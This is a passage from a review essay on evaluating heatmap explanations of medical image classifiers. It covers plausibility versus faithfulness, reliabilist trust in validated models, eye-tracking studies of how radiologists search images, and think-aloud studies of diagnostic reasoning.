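2. A plausibility score compares the explanation with human reasons instead.
3. Models make mistakes, and a method tuned for plausibility will produce convincing explanations for the mistakes too.
4. Convincing explanations make people more likely to accept wrong outputs.
5. Researchers should therefore not use plausibility as a criterion.

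*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also supports the second premise, noting that these scores rely on prior knowledge independent of the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue because people want an explanation to help them understand a decision, not to persuade them that it is correct.

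*PulmoX-Net*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier, uses the kind of evaluation that Jin and colleagues oppose. Clinicians rated 100 Grad-CAM maps for clinical plausibility, and the average was 4.39 out of 5. But the network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, and the maps for its mistakes might have looked just as convincing.

Jin and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why this gap matters. Suppose that a doctor accepts the model's output with a probability $p$ that depends only on how plausible the map looks, and otherwise relies on an unaided diagnosis. If maps are equally plausible whether the model is right or wrong, the accuracy of doctor and model together works out as a weighted average:

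$$A_{\text{team}} = p\,A_{\text{model}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{doctor}}$$

The team's accuracy is a weighted average of the model's and the doctor's, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. If the model is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and the doctor accepts 70% of the model's outputs, the team is right 87% of the time, and the hospital would do better to use the model alone.

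Now suppose the maps look less plausible when the model is wrong, so that the doctor accepts 95% of its correct outputs but only 40% of its wrong ones. If the doctor's own accuracy is 80% in both groups, the team is right about 94% of the time, which is better than either alone. Real doctors also accept or reject advice based on what they see in the image, so a team could outperform both the doctor and the model even with uninformative maps. Still, researchers can measure the factor the theorem identifies, which is whether wrong outputs come with less plausible maps.

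Other researchers want to keep plausibility as a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it because people more easily accept and interpret explanations that match their expectations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and calls it a prerequisite for understanding an explanation. Jin and colleagues give a counterexample to this stronger claim. A classifier identifies a bee in a photograph, but the heatmap puzzlingly highlights a flower. Adding text that names the flower as the important feature makes it clear what the classifier relied on. The explanation is still implausible, because nobody would accept a flower as proof of a bee, but it is easy to understand and reveals a shortcut.

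Jin and colleagues go further and claim that, for a given map, plausibility and faithfulness are statistically independent. If so, agreement with experts would be no evidence that a map is faithful. They derive this from a causal diagram, but the derivation holds only if the model and the expert's explanation have no common cause. In medicine they probably have one, because radiologists and classifiers both learn from X-rays of the same diseases, and the classifier's labels often come from radiologists' reports. If a classifier works well in many hospitals, it probably uses the disease, so a map that highlights the disease is more likely to be faithful than one that highlights a shoulder. Agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, but only if we already know that the classifier works well across hospitals.

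### What an imperfect explanation can still do

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. They hold that an explanation is worth having if it helps clinicians predict what the model will do, make more accurate decisions, or justify those decisions, and that some explanations do this without reproducing the model's reasoning. They conclude that imperfect faithfulness is not a sufficient reason to give up on post-hoc explanations.

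Hatherley and colleagues support the second premise with two comparisons. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Medicine relies on the reasons human experts give, even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. Hatherley and colleagues therefore see no ground for holding software to a higher standard.

The comparison with science is imperfect because a physicist who ignores friction knows what the model leaves out and can often estimate the error, whereas a doctor usually can't tell where a heatmap misrepresents the classifier. The comparison with human experts is better, though a colleague who gives a poor reason can at least answer a question about the heart border.

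The three benefits also depend on faithfulness to different degrees. Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, citing an experiment in which users became better at predicting how changes to the input would affect the output. They regard this as a form of causal understanding. A heatmap can support such understanding only if the highlighted region affects the score, so this benefit depends heavily on faithfulness.

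Heatmaps may help clinicians make more accurate decisions without giving reasons for the classifier's output. A heatmap that draws a radiologist's attention to an overlooked nodule is useful even if the classifier was responding to something else nearby. Hatherley and colleagues cite a trial in which radiologists were better at finding lung lesions when they had heatmaps. To help in this way, a heatmap needs to fall on the lesion, but Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which heatmaps were worse than radiologists at locating disease.

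Hatherley and colleagues' case is weakest on justification. They argue that a good justification need not be the actual reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, but really does so because he fears for his own role. Lack of money is still a good reason to reject it, but they concede that it does not reliably predict what he will do, since he would refuse even if the money were available. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that the classifier detected an opacity may be giving a good reason for the diagnosis, but if the classifier used texture, this reason does not predict how it will classify the next patient. Hatherley and colleagues would combine heatmaps with information about how developers built the system, what data they used and where it is known to fail. That information could justify relying on the system without any heatmap.

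They also accept that explanations can make people follow wrong advice, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. Software could require clinicians to wait 30 seconds or to make their own judgement before it displays the AI's output, or it could show several explanations instead of one. These measures would use up some of the time an overlay might save.

Hatherley and colleagues are probably most persuasive when they argue against expecting one tool to solve every problem with opaque models. A heatmap may help resolve a disagreement between a doctor and a classifier even if it doesn't help detect bias. If a radiologist considers an X-ray clear and the classifier classifies it as pneumonia, the map shows which area to check again. The radiologist can then look at that area and decide without knowing which features the classifier used.

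Even this use has limits, because heatmaps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see" (Grote 2023, *The Allure of Simplicity*). Highlighting an ambiguous area does not make it clearer. If the radiologist sees nothing there, the highlighting may be an artefact, or the classifier may have found a pattern that people have never noticed. Grote thinks this can leave a clinician less certain than before.

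### Trust in tested performance

Several critics would rather base trust on tests of how well a model performs. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people hope to gain from explanations. They advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. Babic and colleagues compare AI with drugs. Many physicians prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials because they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The group wants the FDA to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk AI devices. When they wrote, most medical devices that use AI had reached the US market by a route that does not usually require such trials.

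Philosophers call this position reliabilism. Grote credits Alex John London with first stating it in this debate. London argued in 2019 that medicine is right to accept treatments nobody fully understands if good trials show they work. If a classifier is a medical intervention like any other, doctors may rely on it if good trials show it works. In a later version, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma list four grounds for believing a model's output: validation, robustness tests, a record of earlier use, and expert knowledge.

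Grote agrees that trials should measure benefits to patients, but he does not think classifiers are enough like drugs for the comparison to hold. Researchers often expect a drug to work about as well outside the trial if the participants resembled the patients who will take it, though philosophers dispute how far this holds. A classifier can fail in another hospital in the same city because the equipment or the patients differ. One system for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many of the images taken there impossible to grade.

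Grote also points out that good average performance doesn't guarantee a correct result for each patient. A doctor who knows that a classifier is right 90% of the time still can't tell whether a particular patient is among the other 10%. A heatmap could help if it looks less plausible when the classifier is wrong. Reliabilism also leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the model, which he considers a problem for decisions they should make with patients. He finds Durán and Jongsma's account promising but vague, since a model only slightly better than a bad predecessor could count as reliable.

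Despite these objections, he still favours networks designed with interpretable parts over heatmaps. One such network, for mammograms, incorporates radiologists' way of reasoning from earlier cases. He values heatmaps as a rough check that can expose glaring shortcuts, but worries that combining several kinds of explanation would overload clinicians.

A hospital could also apply the reliabilist standard to the heatmap itself, by testing whether clinicians do better with the classifier and its map than with the classifier alone. Hatherley and colleagues could accept this test, since they defend explanations by what those explanations achieve.

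### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on four matters of fact:

1. Whether gaze shows reasoning. If radiologists sometimes look straight at a tumour without recognising it, or recognise one without looking at it directly, then even a perfect match between heatmap and gaze would be poor evidence that a model shares their reasons.

2. Whether heatmaps agree with gaze. The maps of classifiers trained without gaze data would have to match a radiologist's gaze on a particular X-ray better than a generic map does, and ideally as well as another radiologist's gaze.

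3. Whether heatmaps track what the model used. Hatherley and colleagues need this to be at least roughly true if heatmaps are to help clinicians predict a classifier's behaviour. Ghassemi and colleagues could grant it and still object that a correctly highlighted region contains more than one possible reason.

4. Whether clinicians make better decisions with heatmaps. Hatherley and colleagues expect that, under the right conditions, maps will help clinicians distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, while Jin and colleagues expect convincing maps to increase acceptance of both. Overall accuracy can rise in either case if the model is better than the clinicians, so a study has to count separately how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

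## What eye tracking shows about how radiologists search

A match between a heatmap and a radiologist's gaze suggests that the model and the radiologist had similar reasons only if the radiologist's eyes stop at the evidence and mostly skip the rest. Experiments since the 1970s have found that radiologists notice a good deal without looking at it directly, and that they can look directly at a tumour without recognising it. The anatomy of the eye still lends some support to the idea that their eyes stop at the evidence, because people see fine detail only in a small area around the point of gaze, about two degrees across, or the width of a thumb at arm's length. A radiologist therefore has to look straight at a nodule (a small round spot in the lung that may be an early cancer) to judge its edge.

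### What an expert sees in the first second

In 1975, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists a series of normal and abnormal chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each, too short a time for the eyes to move to a chosen spot and inspect it. The radiologists identified 70% of the abnormal cases from this single glance and 97% when they could look for as long as they liked.

Kundel and Nodine concluded that an expert's search begins with the whole image. Bertram, Helle and colleagues (2013) summarise this account, usually called the global-focal model, in *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception*. The expert first compares a blurry impression of the entire picture with a remembered pattern of normal anatomy, then looks straight at any spot where the two differ and inspects it in detail. A beginner has no such pattern and must search from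 place to place.

Kundel, Nodine and two colleagues tested the idea on mammograms in 2007. They tracked the eye movements of nine readers, from trainees to full-time breast specialists, on 20 normal mammograms and 20 with subtle cancers. The median time before a reader's gaze first landed on a cancer was 1.13 seconds, enough for only three or four fixations. Readers who found the cancers sooner also tended to diagnose more accurately, and the time they took to reach them accounted for 81% of the variance in performance. With nine readers this is suggestive at best, and experience could have improved both speed and accuracy without one causing the other. Still, something must have guided their gaze, since Bertram and colleagues note that the cancers in this line of work were often more than 20 degrees from where the reader's gaze started, far outside the area of sharp vision.

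A study of CT scans supports the same conclusion. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections through the body, often several hundred, which the radiologist scrolls through. Geoffrey Rubin's group recorded 13 radiologists reading 40 lung CTs. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the group had placed an average of 3.9 artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide, at random positions in each pair of lungs. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* reports that the radiologists' gaze covered only 26% of the lung tissue but landed on about 75% of the nodules. Because the positions were random, an unguided gaze covering that much tissue would have landed on only about a quarter of them. The radiologists must have noticed many of the nodules in their peripheral vision before looking straight at them.

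Critics accept most of these results but question the explanation. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review, points out that people can shift their attention without moving their eyes, and faster than their eyes can move. A reader might therefore attend to several places in the first second, find the cancer, and then look at it only to confirm it. Simple features can also guide a search. Someone looking for lung nodules is drawn to anything small, white and round, without having to compare the whole chest with a remembered one. On this view, the "global" stage is several ordinary processes working together.

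The model may also fit some images better than others. Matsumoto, Terao and colleagues (2011), in *Where Do Neurologists Look When Viewing Brain CT Images?*, doubt that it describes how doctors read brain scans. In one of their cases, neurologists took a median of 11.5 seconds to look at an important part of a stroke. That delay is weaker evidence against a fast first impression than it seems, because the part lay inside a much larger damaged area where their gaze already was when the image appeared. They may have recognised the stroke at once and worked out its extent later. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, treat it as an open question whether conclusions from flat images hold for stacks of slices.

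Under either explanation of the first second, a radiologist can gather evidence from part of an image before looking directly at it. If an abnormality is large and obvious, the radiologist may identify it with peripheral vision alone, and the gaze map would then show little colour there. A classifier's heatmap that covered the abnormality would disagree with the gaze map, even though the classifier and the radiologist had used the same evidence.

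### Three ways to miss a nodule

Conversely, radiologists often look at an abnormality and don't report it. In a 1978 study, Kundel, Nodine and Dennis Carmody sorted missed lung nodules by whether the radiologist had looked at them and for how long. About 30% of the misses were search errors, in which the gaze never came close to the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, in which the gaze passed over the nodule too briefly for the radiologist to make out what it was. About 45% were decision errors, in which the gaze stayed long enough for that, or returned repeatedly, but the radiologist still left the nodule out of the report.

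Radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. For a decision error, the gaze map can be as red over the missed nodule as it is over a nodule the same radiologist reported. A heatmap that also highlights the missed nodule therefore matches where the radiologist looked but not what the radiologist concluded.

In the 2007 mammography study, for example, the nine readers looked at most of the 20 cancers, but the best reader recognised 17 and the worst recognised two. A researcher who used the worst reader's eye-tracking recordings as a guide to expert evidence would still find that the reader had looked in many of the right places.

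Recognition and decision errors differ only in dwell time, and the boundary between them, which researchers have often set at about one second, is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a radiologist's gaze rests on a missed nodule for 0.8 seconds in total. A one-second boundary makes this a recognition error, in which the radiologist supposedly never identified the spot as a possible nodule, but a half-second boundary makes it a decision error, in which the radiologist supposedly considered the spot and rejected it. Gregory DiGirolamo, a psychologist who studies missed nodules, calls the threshold for conscious recognition arbitrary in CDAS's *Eye-tracking to find missed Lung Nodules*, a project summary on the US National Cancer Institute's data-access site. The 1978 categories are still useful for separating nodules that nobody inspected from nodules that somebody did, because that distinction requires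 no assumption about what the radiologist was thinking.

Radiologists can also overlook something far more conspicuous than a nodule. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CTs for nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

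Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attention is on another task. Training doesn't seem to eliminate it. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants from various fields. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The results were consistent with anything from a sizeable benefit of expertise to a small disadvantage.

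Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla, but Lauren Williams and colleagues found the same effect with disease. Radiology Today reports that many radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a large breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes on the same scan. In a follow-up study, radiologists asked to look for these abnormalities found them easily. The abnormalities were equally visible in both studies, so the difference came from the instructions.

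Researchers who compare heatmaps with gaze may be comparing data from different tasks. A radiologist told to look for nodules will search differently from one writing a general report, and neither has the same task as a classifier that scores 14 findings separately. A classifier's heatmap for an enlarged heart could look quite unlike the gaze of someone looking for nodules, even if that person would have used the same evidence to judge the size of the heart.

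### When the eyes react and the radiologist does not

DiGirolamo suspects that in some recognition errors, the radiologist detects the nodule without being aware of it. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (2025), DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues had six experienced radiologists and six people without medical training search 18 chest CTs. Nine scans contained a total of 16 nodules, and the other nine were normal. An eye tracker measured how long each person looked at the position of a missed nodule and how wide their pupils were at the time, because pupils widen with arousal. For comparison, the researchers took the same measurements at the same positions on the normal scans.

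The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules, or about 57 misses in total. Their gaze stayed on missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds on normal tissue, and their pupils were about 7% larger in area when they looked at the missed nodules. The untrained participants showed no significant difference in either measure. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that part of the radiologist's visual system had detected the nodule without the radiologist becoming aware of it, and that this ability comes from training in radiology.

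Claiming that a detection was non-conscious requires ruling out that the radiologist noticed the spot and decided against it. In earlier work by DiGirolamo, according to Radiology Business, radiologists clicked the left mouse button on nodules they wanted to report and the right button on places where they had only considered one. The right clicks remove most of the cases Kundel would have called decision errors. But a doubt too brief for a click would still count as non-conscious, and a difference of 53 milliseconds seems compatible with such a doubt.

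The claim about training is less secure. DiGirolamo and colleagues tested each group separately. They found a significant difference among radiologists but not among controls, which doesn't establish that the groups differ from each other. With only six people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect in the controls.

If the finding holds up, eye recordings contain information about disease that the radiologist couldn't have put into words. In a conference abstract, *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2023) report that a machine-learning program located 78% of the missed nodules from these eye signals alone. The abstract does not report how many healthy places the program also flagged, which would determine whether a hospital could use it. If the program found most missed nodules but also flagged dozens of blood vessels,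 checking them would take the radiologist more time than the program saved.

An ordinary gaze map would hardly show the effect. A spot with 228 milliseconds of dwell time would get only about 30% more colour than one with 175 milliseconds, and both would look faint beside a heart border the radiologist had studied for two seconds. The map's blurring would also merge the nodule with its surroundings. DiGirolamo and colleagues had to know where the nodules were and compare those exact positions with normal scans to detect the effect.

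### Searching in depth

A gaze map discards the order of fixations, which in CT separates two styles of search. Drew, Wolfe and colleagues described these styles in another study from 2013, in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a systematic review, explains that "scanners" look over a whole slice before scrolling to the next. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one quarter of the lungs while scrolling quickly through the stack, then repeat this for the next quarter.

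Drillers covered more of the lungs, found more nodules and left fewer nodules unviewed. But the radiologists had chosen their own search styles, and the drillers tended to have more experience with chest CT, which may explain some of their advantage. A fairer test would be to teach each style to comparable groups of trainees.

A plausible reason why drilling helps is that small nodules appear and vanish suddenly as a radiologist scrolls, whereas blood vessels continue from slice to slice. Eyes that stay in one place can pick up this flicker. *Computational assessment of visual search strategies in volumetric medical images* gives this explanation some support. It compares gaze with saliency maps in the vision-research sense, meaning predictions of what will catch the eye. Drillers' fixations were a better fit for maps that accounted for change between slices, while scanners' fixations were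 a better fit for maps of single slices. The same pattern appeared among 19 radiologists reading five clinical chest CTs.

A small example shows what a gaze map loses. Take a scan with only two slices, and suppose that each radiologist spends one second on the left lung and one second on the right lung in each slice:

| Reader | 1st second | 2nd second | 3rd second | 4th second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
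| Scanner | slice 1, left | slice 1, right | slice 2, left | slice 2, right |
| Driller | slice 1, left | slice 2, left | slice 1, right | slice 2, right |

Both readers have the same dwell time in all four places, so their gaze maps are identical. Only the driller saw the left lung change from one slice to the next without looking away. If that change revealed a nodule, a heatmap could match the driller's gaze map perfectly without showing how the driller found it.

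The order in which people look at regions also matters for still images. Brunyé, Carney and colleagues (2014), in *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, recorded seven pathologists examining ten digital slides of breast tissue. On each slide, a specialist had marked the region most important for the diagnosis, and software had identified the region most likely to catch the eye. Three trainees and two breast specialists looked at the important region equally often, averaging 9.7 fixations per slide. But when they looked at both regions, the trainees looked at the eye-catching one first in 14 of 17 cases, while the specialists looked at the important one first in 7 of 9.

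The number of fixations on the important region also did not predict whether a pathologist would reach the right diagnosis. This was a pilot study of seven people, too few to rule out a connection. Still, a gaze map of that region would not have distinguished trainees from specialists or shown who had the right diagnosis.

### What experts do differently

Matsumoto and colleagues compared 12 neurologists with 12 controls (nurses, technicians, psychologists and medical students). Each person looked at six brain CT images, one of them normal, for 20 seconds each and tried to diagnose a stroke or a bleed. They then compared both groups' gaze with a saliency map of the kind used in vision research, which marked areas whose contrast made them stand out.

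On the normal image, both groups spent much of their time on the fluid-filled spaces along the midline, which stood out most. The neurologists knew that a stroke could also appear in the brain tissue on either side, and they looked widely over it even though it hardly stood out. The controls largely passed over this tissue.

On an image of a large stroke, the controls looked at a bright spot of calcium, a harmless effect of ageing, which the neurologists mostly ignored. Nine of the 12 neurologists and three of the 12 controls looked at an inconspicuous part of the stroke, the area supplied by the anterior cerebral artery. Damage there can mean that the large artery feeding it is blocked, so the area helps to explain the stroke. The neurologists also spent significantly longer on it. The comparison for this area is biased towards finding a difference, because Matsumoto and colleagues chose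 the area after seeing where the neurologists' gaze had concentrated. The results for the normal scan and the calcium spot do not depend on that choice, but they come from inspecting the gaze maps by eye.

Looking at the damaged area did not always lead to a correct diagnosis. The neurologists as a group paid attention to the area damaged by a very recent, barely visible stroke, but only six of the 12 diagnosed it correctly.

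Bertram and colleagues tested whether experts take in more at each glance. They turned abdominal CTs into videos running from the diaphragm to the pelvis at 7, 14 or 28 slices per second, and showed them to seven radiologists, nine radiographers (who make CT scans but don't diagnose from them) and 22 psychology students. Viewers could not pause or go back. They had to watch for enlarged lymph nodes, which are hard to tell from normal ones, and for more obvious abnormalities such as cysts.

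In 84% of cases, the radiologists judged correctly whether enlarged nodes were present. The other two groups did about as well as chance. Speed made no significant difference, and the radiologists were right 86% of the time even at 28 slices per second, much faster than anyone reads in practice.

Most lymph nodes in the abdomen lie in front of the spine. Radiologists and radiographers both knew this and looked there more than the students did. When a node was enlarged, the share of radiologists' fixations in that area rose from 30% to 54%, while the other groups' share did not change. In this case gaze tracked recognition quite well, because only the people who could tell an enlarged node from a normal one looked more.

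The pattern reversed when the abnormality was obvious. One video showed a kidney and urinary tract swollen by urine that could not drain. The table shows the share of each group's fixations that fell in the affected areas, on slices with and without the swelling, and how many people reported an abnormality.

| Group | Without swelling | With swelling | Reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 20.9% | 23.4% | 7 of 7 |
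| Radiographers | 20.7% | 40.1% | 8 of 9 |
| Students | 22.3% | 29.7% | 8 of 22 |

All seven radiologists found the swelling, but they looked at it hardly more than they looked at the same places when there was no swelling. Bertram and colleagues infer that experts needed less visual information to identify it. The radiologists may also have recognised it at once and gone back to checking lymph nodes, which they had to do at the same time. The students noticed something and looked at it, but most didn't judge it abnormal.

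This comparison rests on a single video, but it suggests that expert gaze may not be the ideal standard for a heatmap. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the swollen urinary tract would have matched the radiographers' gaze better than the radiologists', even though the radiologists were the experts and made no mistakes.

The results also complicate the global-focal model. If experts take in more at each glance, they should make longer jumps, and several earlier studies of still images had found that they do. Bertram and colleagues therefore predicted longer jumps for the radiologists but found shorter ones, averaging 2.3 degrees against 2.6 for radiographers and 2.9 for students. When enlarged nodes were on the screen, the radiologists' jumps shrank to 1.5 degrees. Lymph nodes lie close together, so it makes sense to check them one by one with short jumps. Wide peripheral vision may explain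 how experts find a suspicious place, but it does not help them much when they compare small things in a known location.

Therefore, no simple rule such as "experts make fewer fixations" or "experts make longer jumps" seems to hold across tasks. In a 2026 preprint, *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues write that no physiological marker of expertise in reading chest X-rays exists yet. They are looking for one in microsaccades, the tiny movements the eye makes during a fixation.

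### What a recording can settle

A gaze recording is strong evidence of whether a radiologist inspected a small detail. If the radiologist's eyes never came near a 5 mm nodule, the radiologist cannot have examined its edge, even if the report describes it. An overlay that drew attention to the nodule might have prevented this kind of miss, but it would help less if the radiologist had already studied the nodule and dismissed it. Recordings can also show where experts know to search, as they did for the lymph nodes in front of the spine.

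Gaze maps show where a radiologist looked, but they are much weaker evidence of which parts of the image supported the diagnosis, because radiologists also look at whatever they have to rule out. If a gaze map perfectly matched a heatmap that accurately showed what a pneumonia classifier used, either the radiologist checked nothing else or the classifier used regions irrelevant to pneumonia. We should therefore expect low agreement over the whole image even when the classifier and the radiologist used the same evidence.

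Researchers can narrow the gap by giving the radiologist the same question as the classifier and using only the fixations just before the radiologist mentions the finding, as Lee and colleagues did when they prepared the training data for GazeX. This removes much of the gaze data that comes from routine checking. It still can't recover evidence that the radiologist picked up through peripheral vision, or distinguish two people who look at the same place for different reasons. One radiologist may stare at a blurred heart border because it suggests pneumonia, and another because the patient seems to have moved during the exposure. Their eye movements would look the same, so researchers would have to ask them which one suspected pneumonia.

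## What think-aloud studies show about diagnostic reasoning

The usual way to study how clinicians reason is a think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. Researchers then analyse the transcript, called a protocol. Someone multiplying 24 by 15 might say "ten times 24 is 240, half of that is 120, so 360", which shows how they reached the answer. Similarly, a radiologist who says "I can't see the edge of the heart here, so this may be pneumonia" explains how a place on the image led to a diagnosis, which a gaze recording doesn't show.

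### Collecting and coding the talk

Clinicians in a think-aloud study either talk while they read the image (a concurrent protocol) or explain afterwards what they were thinking (a retrospective protocol). The retrospective protocol leaves the reading undisturbed but relies on memory. In *Elicitation of Diagnosis Strategy During Scanning Chest X-Rays*, Aoki, Morishita and colleagues used recordings of doctors' eye movements to help them remember. Ten of the 20 doctors specialised in radiology or respiratory medicine and ten in surgery or acute care. The researchers expected the recordings to bring out reasoning that ordinary protocols miss, but a doctor shown a recording could also invent a reason for a fixation that had none.

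Researchers then divide the transcript into short pieces and assign each piece to a category. Azevedo (1998), in *Expert Problem Solving in a Visual Medical Domain*, collected 200 protocols from radiologists reading mammograms and used three main categories: what the reader knew at that moment, such as a finding or a diagnosis; reasoning steps, such as proposing a hypothesis; and planning and goals. A second coder independently categorized 20 of the protocols, with a reliability of 0.92. This agreement means the coders applied the categories in nearly the same way, but it doesn't show that the radiologists' words matched their thoughts.

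Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the psychologists who did most to establish the think-aloud method, also raised the main doubts about it. As Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2008) point out in *Interactions of perceptual and conceptual processing*, Ericsson and Simon named perceptual tasks as a difficult area for thinking aloud and discussed whether talking might change the thinking. Reading X-rays is largely a perceptual task. Morita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which expert radiologists told abnormal X-rays from normal ones within half a second. Nobody can say "the left lung looks too white at the bottom" in that time, so any explanation must come after the judgement. The explanation may be correct, but the radiologist may also have worked it out from the diagnosis.

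Think-aloud protocols are better evidence of which diagnoses a radiologist considered and what information they looked for than of how they recognised a shape. A nodule's texture may have influenced the diagnosis even if the radiologist never mentioned it.

### Moving between seeing and explaining

In the classic work of this kind, *Expertise in a Complex Skill* (1988), Alan Lesgold's group ran two studies in which experienced radiologists and trainees (residents) talked through chest X-rays. According to Azevedo, the experts quickly called up a general mental pattern of chest anatomy and adjusted it to fit the patient. Anything that didn't fit the adjusted pattern was a possible sign of disease. When a patient has a curved spine, for example, an expert can allow for the heart being pushed to one side and focus on what remains unexplained. The trainees sometimes failed to test the pattern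 they had called up, or were slow to find a suitable one. The experts' approach did not always succeed either.

Lesgold, Glaser and colleagues (1984) reported in *Radiological Expertise and Its Acquisition*, an early summary of the project, that novices were more likely than experts to keep a mistaken reading when the patient's history contradicted it. Novices also struggled when one feature of the image belonged to two different structures. An X-ray flattens the chest, so a single white area may come from a rib, a blood vessel and a nodule lying behind one another. An expert works out which structure produced each part of that area, while a heatmap gives the whole area a single score.

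Morita and colleagues measured how readers alternate between looking and reasoning. Five radiologists, with an average of 11 years' experience, and five trainees, with less than two years', read 13 chest CTs, judged whether a lung nodule was malignant, and wrote a report. They talked throughout, and an experimenter prompted anyone who fell silent for about ten seconds. None received a clinical history. The radiologists were faster and appeared more accurate, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.63 for the trainees.

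Software split the transcripts into words and looked up each word in a dictionary the researchers had tagged. They tagged "spicula", a spike on the edge of a nodule, as a percept because a reader can see it on the scan, and "tuberculosis" as a concept because a reader has to infer it. Two of the researchers tagged the words independently and agreed on 91% of them.

Morita and colleagues divided each reading into four equal periods. The trainees used fewer percept words as time went on and more concept words near the end, as if they described the scan first and then drew a conclusion. The radiologists named several possible diseases in the first quarter. They kept mentioning new visual features for longer than the trainees did, and switched more often between viewing the scan and writing the report. Their hypotheses probably guided what they looked for next.

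The radiologists also mentioned new visual features while writing their reports. Morita and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were recalling these features from memory as they settled on a diagnosis, because the report screen contained no images. But the researchers classified participants as writing whenever they weren't scrolling through the scan, so a radiologist could have been looking at a stationary slice on the screen beside the report, which an eye tracker would have detected.

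The statistics are also weaker evidence about radiologists in general than they appear to be. Morita and colleagues averaged across the five people in each group and treated the 13 scans as the sample. Their results show that the differences between these two groups held across scans, but one or two unusually talkative radiologists could have produced much of the pattern. Morita and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may be better at putting their thoughts into words.

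Azevedo found less alternation in mammography. Ten staff radiologists and ten residents read ten difficult cases, and in the 40 protocols he analysed closely, they mostly worked from findings towards a diagnosis. Sometimes they started from a suspected diagnosis and looked for evidence, depending on their experience and how typical the case was. The two groups made similar numbers of errors and used the same types of reasoning steps. Azevedo suggests that mammography is a narrow task that leaves little room for different strategies. An early hypothesis may therefore matter more on a chest scan, where many diseases can look alike.

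In *Transfer of expertise*, Gegenfurtner and Seppänen (2013) combined speech with eye tracking. They used gaze to study which parts of an image participants selected, and speech to study how participants organised what they saw and connected it with what they knew. Five of the nine participants specialised in PET, which shows the body's metabolism, and four in CT, which shows its anatomy. All nine read the same patient cases in the technology they specialised in, in combined PET/CT, and in the other group's technology.

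The participants did about as well on the combined images as on familiar ones, but their skill did not carry over to the unfamiliar technology. With only nine people, the study could have missed a moderate decline on the combined images. The poor results on the unfamiliar images still suggest that readers need to know both the disease and how it looks in that kind of image. Most radiologists are also unfamiliar with Grad-CAM maps, and skill in reading X-rays may not help them much in interpreting the colours.

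### Reasons that have no single place

Van der Gijp, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretation of radiological images*, listed the knowledge and skills that image reading requires. They collected items from earlier research, discussed them with nine experts, and tested the list on protocols from ten clerks (students on a hospital placement). The final list has three kinds of knowledge and 13 skills, most of them grouped under perception, analysis or synthesis.

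Perception means finding things in the image. It includes pattern recognition, which the framework defines as recognising a diagnosis "directly and unconsciously". A coder can identify the diagnosis in the transcript, but not the process that led to it. Analysis includes describing a finding, comparing it with the patient's earlier images, and deciding whether it matters clinically. Synthesis means connecting the findings with one another and with clinical information, ranking and rejecting possible diagnoses, and arriving at advice. Readers may use clinical information, such as the reason for the examination, at any stage.

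*Volumetric and two-dimensional image interpretation show different cognitive processes in learners* describes a study in which 20 clerks thought aloud while reading full CT stacks and single CT slices. Van Der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in Knowledge and Skills used for Interpretation of Radiologic Volume Datasets*, concluded that reading stacks draws mostly on perception and reading single images mostly on synthesis. A heatmap may therefore correspond to a larger share of the work on a stack, where much of the task is finding the abnormality, than on a single image. Experienced radiologists may divide their effort differently from students.

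In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads a chest X-ray showing an enlarged heart and clear lungs, using the patient's history and last year's X-ray. A classifier receives only the new X-ray, so its Grad-CAM heatmaps can't reflect the history or the earlier image.

| What the radiologist says | What a heatmap could show |
|---|---|
| "She was standing with her chest against the detector, so I can trust the size of the heart." | Perhaps colour on a position marker at the edge of the image |
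| "The heart is 16 cm across and the chest is 29, so the heart is enlarged." | Colour over the heart and perhaps the chest wall, but no measurement or ratio |
| "The lungs are clear and the vessels aren't congested." | Little or no colour over the lungs |
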